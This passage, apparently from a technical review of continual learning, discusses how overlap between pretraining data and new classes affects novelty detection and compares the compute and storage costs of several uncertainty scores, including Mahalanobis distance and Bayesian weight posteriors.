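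Pretraining also complicates any such test, because a class can be new to the continual learner even though the pretrained model was trained on thousands of similar images. If the pretrained model's features already separate huskies from wolves, a detector trained only on wolves can flag huskies as new much more easily than it can flag an animal absent from the pretraining data. ImageNet-R has this problem because all its classes also occur in ImageNet, which is often used for pretraining.

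Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning After Model Deployment*, provide some evidence on how much this matters. Their system learns half the classes of a dataset, then receives a stream that also contains the other half. It flags images by their Mahalanobis distance in a frozen model's features, asks for their labels and updates the averages of the new classes. They compared three pretrained models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet:

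| Pretrained model | Pretraining | Average F1 score for detection |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | With labels, without 389 ImageNet classes similar to the test classes | 66.4% |
| DINO | Without labels | 70.6% |
| DINOv2 | Without labels | 78.7% |

The model that had not trained on similar classes did worst, as one would expect if overlap makes detection easier, but it is also smaller than the other two and was trained differently. The 8-point gap between DINO and DINOv2 shows that the quality of the pretrained model can matter a great deal even when neither model's training data excludes the test classes. Kaymak and colleagues say that DINOv2 leaks no class information because it was trained without labels, but a model can also learn to recognise a kind of object from unlabelled images. Measuring the effect of overlap would require two otherwise identical models, one trained with the later classes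 and one without.

Overlap between the pretraining data and the new classes probably makes all detectors, including Bayesian ones, look better than they would on classes absent from pretraining. It could also hide an advantage of weight uncertainty. If the pretrained features already separate the new classes clearly, a score that takes little compute may work well enough that sampling weights adds little.

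### What the different scores cost

The following table compares the cost of scoring one image. It leaves out anything the continual learner already needs for other purposes:

| Score | Passes through the network | Additional storage |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, entropy or energy | 1 | None |
| TOOD | 1 | Example images from every task, unless the learner already stores them |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | One average per class and a shared covariance |
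| Similarity to prompt keys | No extra passes | None |
| Gaussian weight posterior, 100 samples | 100 | A standard deviation for every weight |
| Ten separate posteriors, 100 samples each | 1,000 | A mean and a standard deviation for every weight and task |

TOOD's results on CIFAR-10 were stable with about 50 to 100 stored images. The 200 images used in its main experiments take up only about 0.6 megabytes, and replay methods already store such images. Udayangani and colleagues measured 4.57 milliseconds per image with a linear layer and 4.59 milliseconds with their own output layer. Kaymak and colleagues' system takes less than 15 milliseconds to detect a new image and update the class average.

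Full weight posteriors need far more compute and memory for models of this size. Udayangani and colleagues' image model has about 86 million weights. Running 100 passes one after another, at 4.57 milliseconds each, would take almost half a second per image. Ten separate Gaussian posteriors would require 1.72 billion numbers, or about 6.9 gigabytes at standard precision. The class averages and covariance for 200 classes with 768 features each would fit in 3 megabytes.

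A distribution over only the last layer avoids most of this computation and storage. The program computes the image's features once and draws 100 sets of output weights. Applying these weights takes about 15 million multiplications with 768 features and 200 classes, compared with roughly 17 billion for one pass through the whole model. Bayesian adapters, which put a distribution over small modules added to a pretrained model, would also save storage. They would save less computation if the modules are spread throughout the model, because each sample then changes the features and requires a new pass through the later layers.

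The number of passes matters less when a learner checks for a task boundary than when it screens every image. A training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes per image, so scoring a whole batch with ten weight samples before each step would more than quadruple the computation. Scoring a tenth of the images would increase it by only about a third, and the average score over those images could still reveal an abrupt task switch.

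For single images, a system could sample weights only when one forward pass already gives a high uncertainty score. This would help with ambiguous images, where mutual information might distinguish disagreement among the sampled networks from ordinary ambiguity. But it would skip unseen images that the single network classifies with great confidence, where an independent warning would be most useful. To have any chance of catching them, the system has to run the extra passes on every image.
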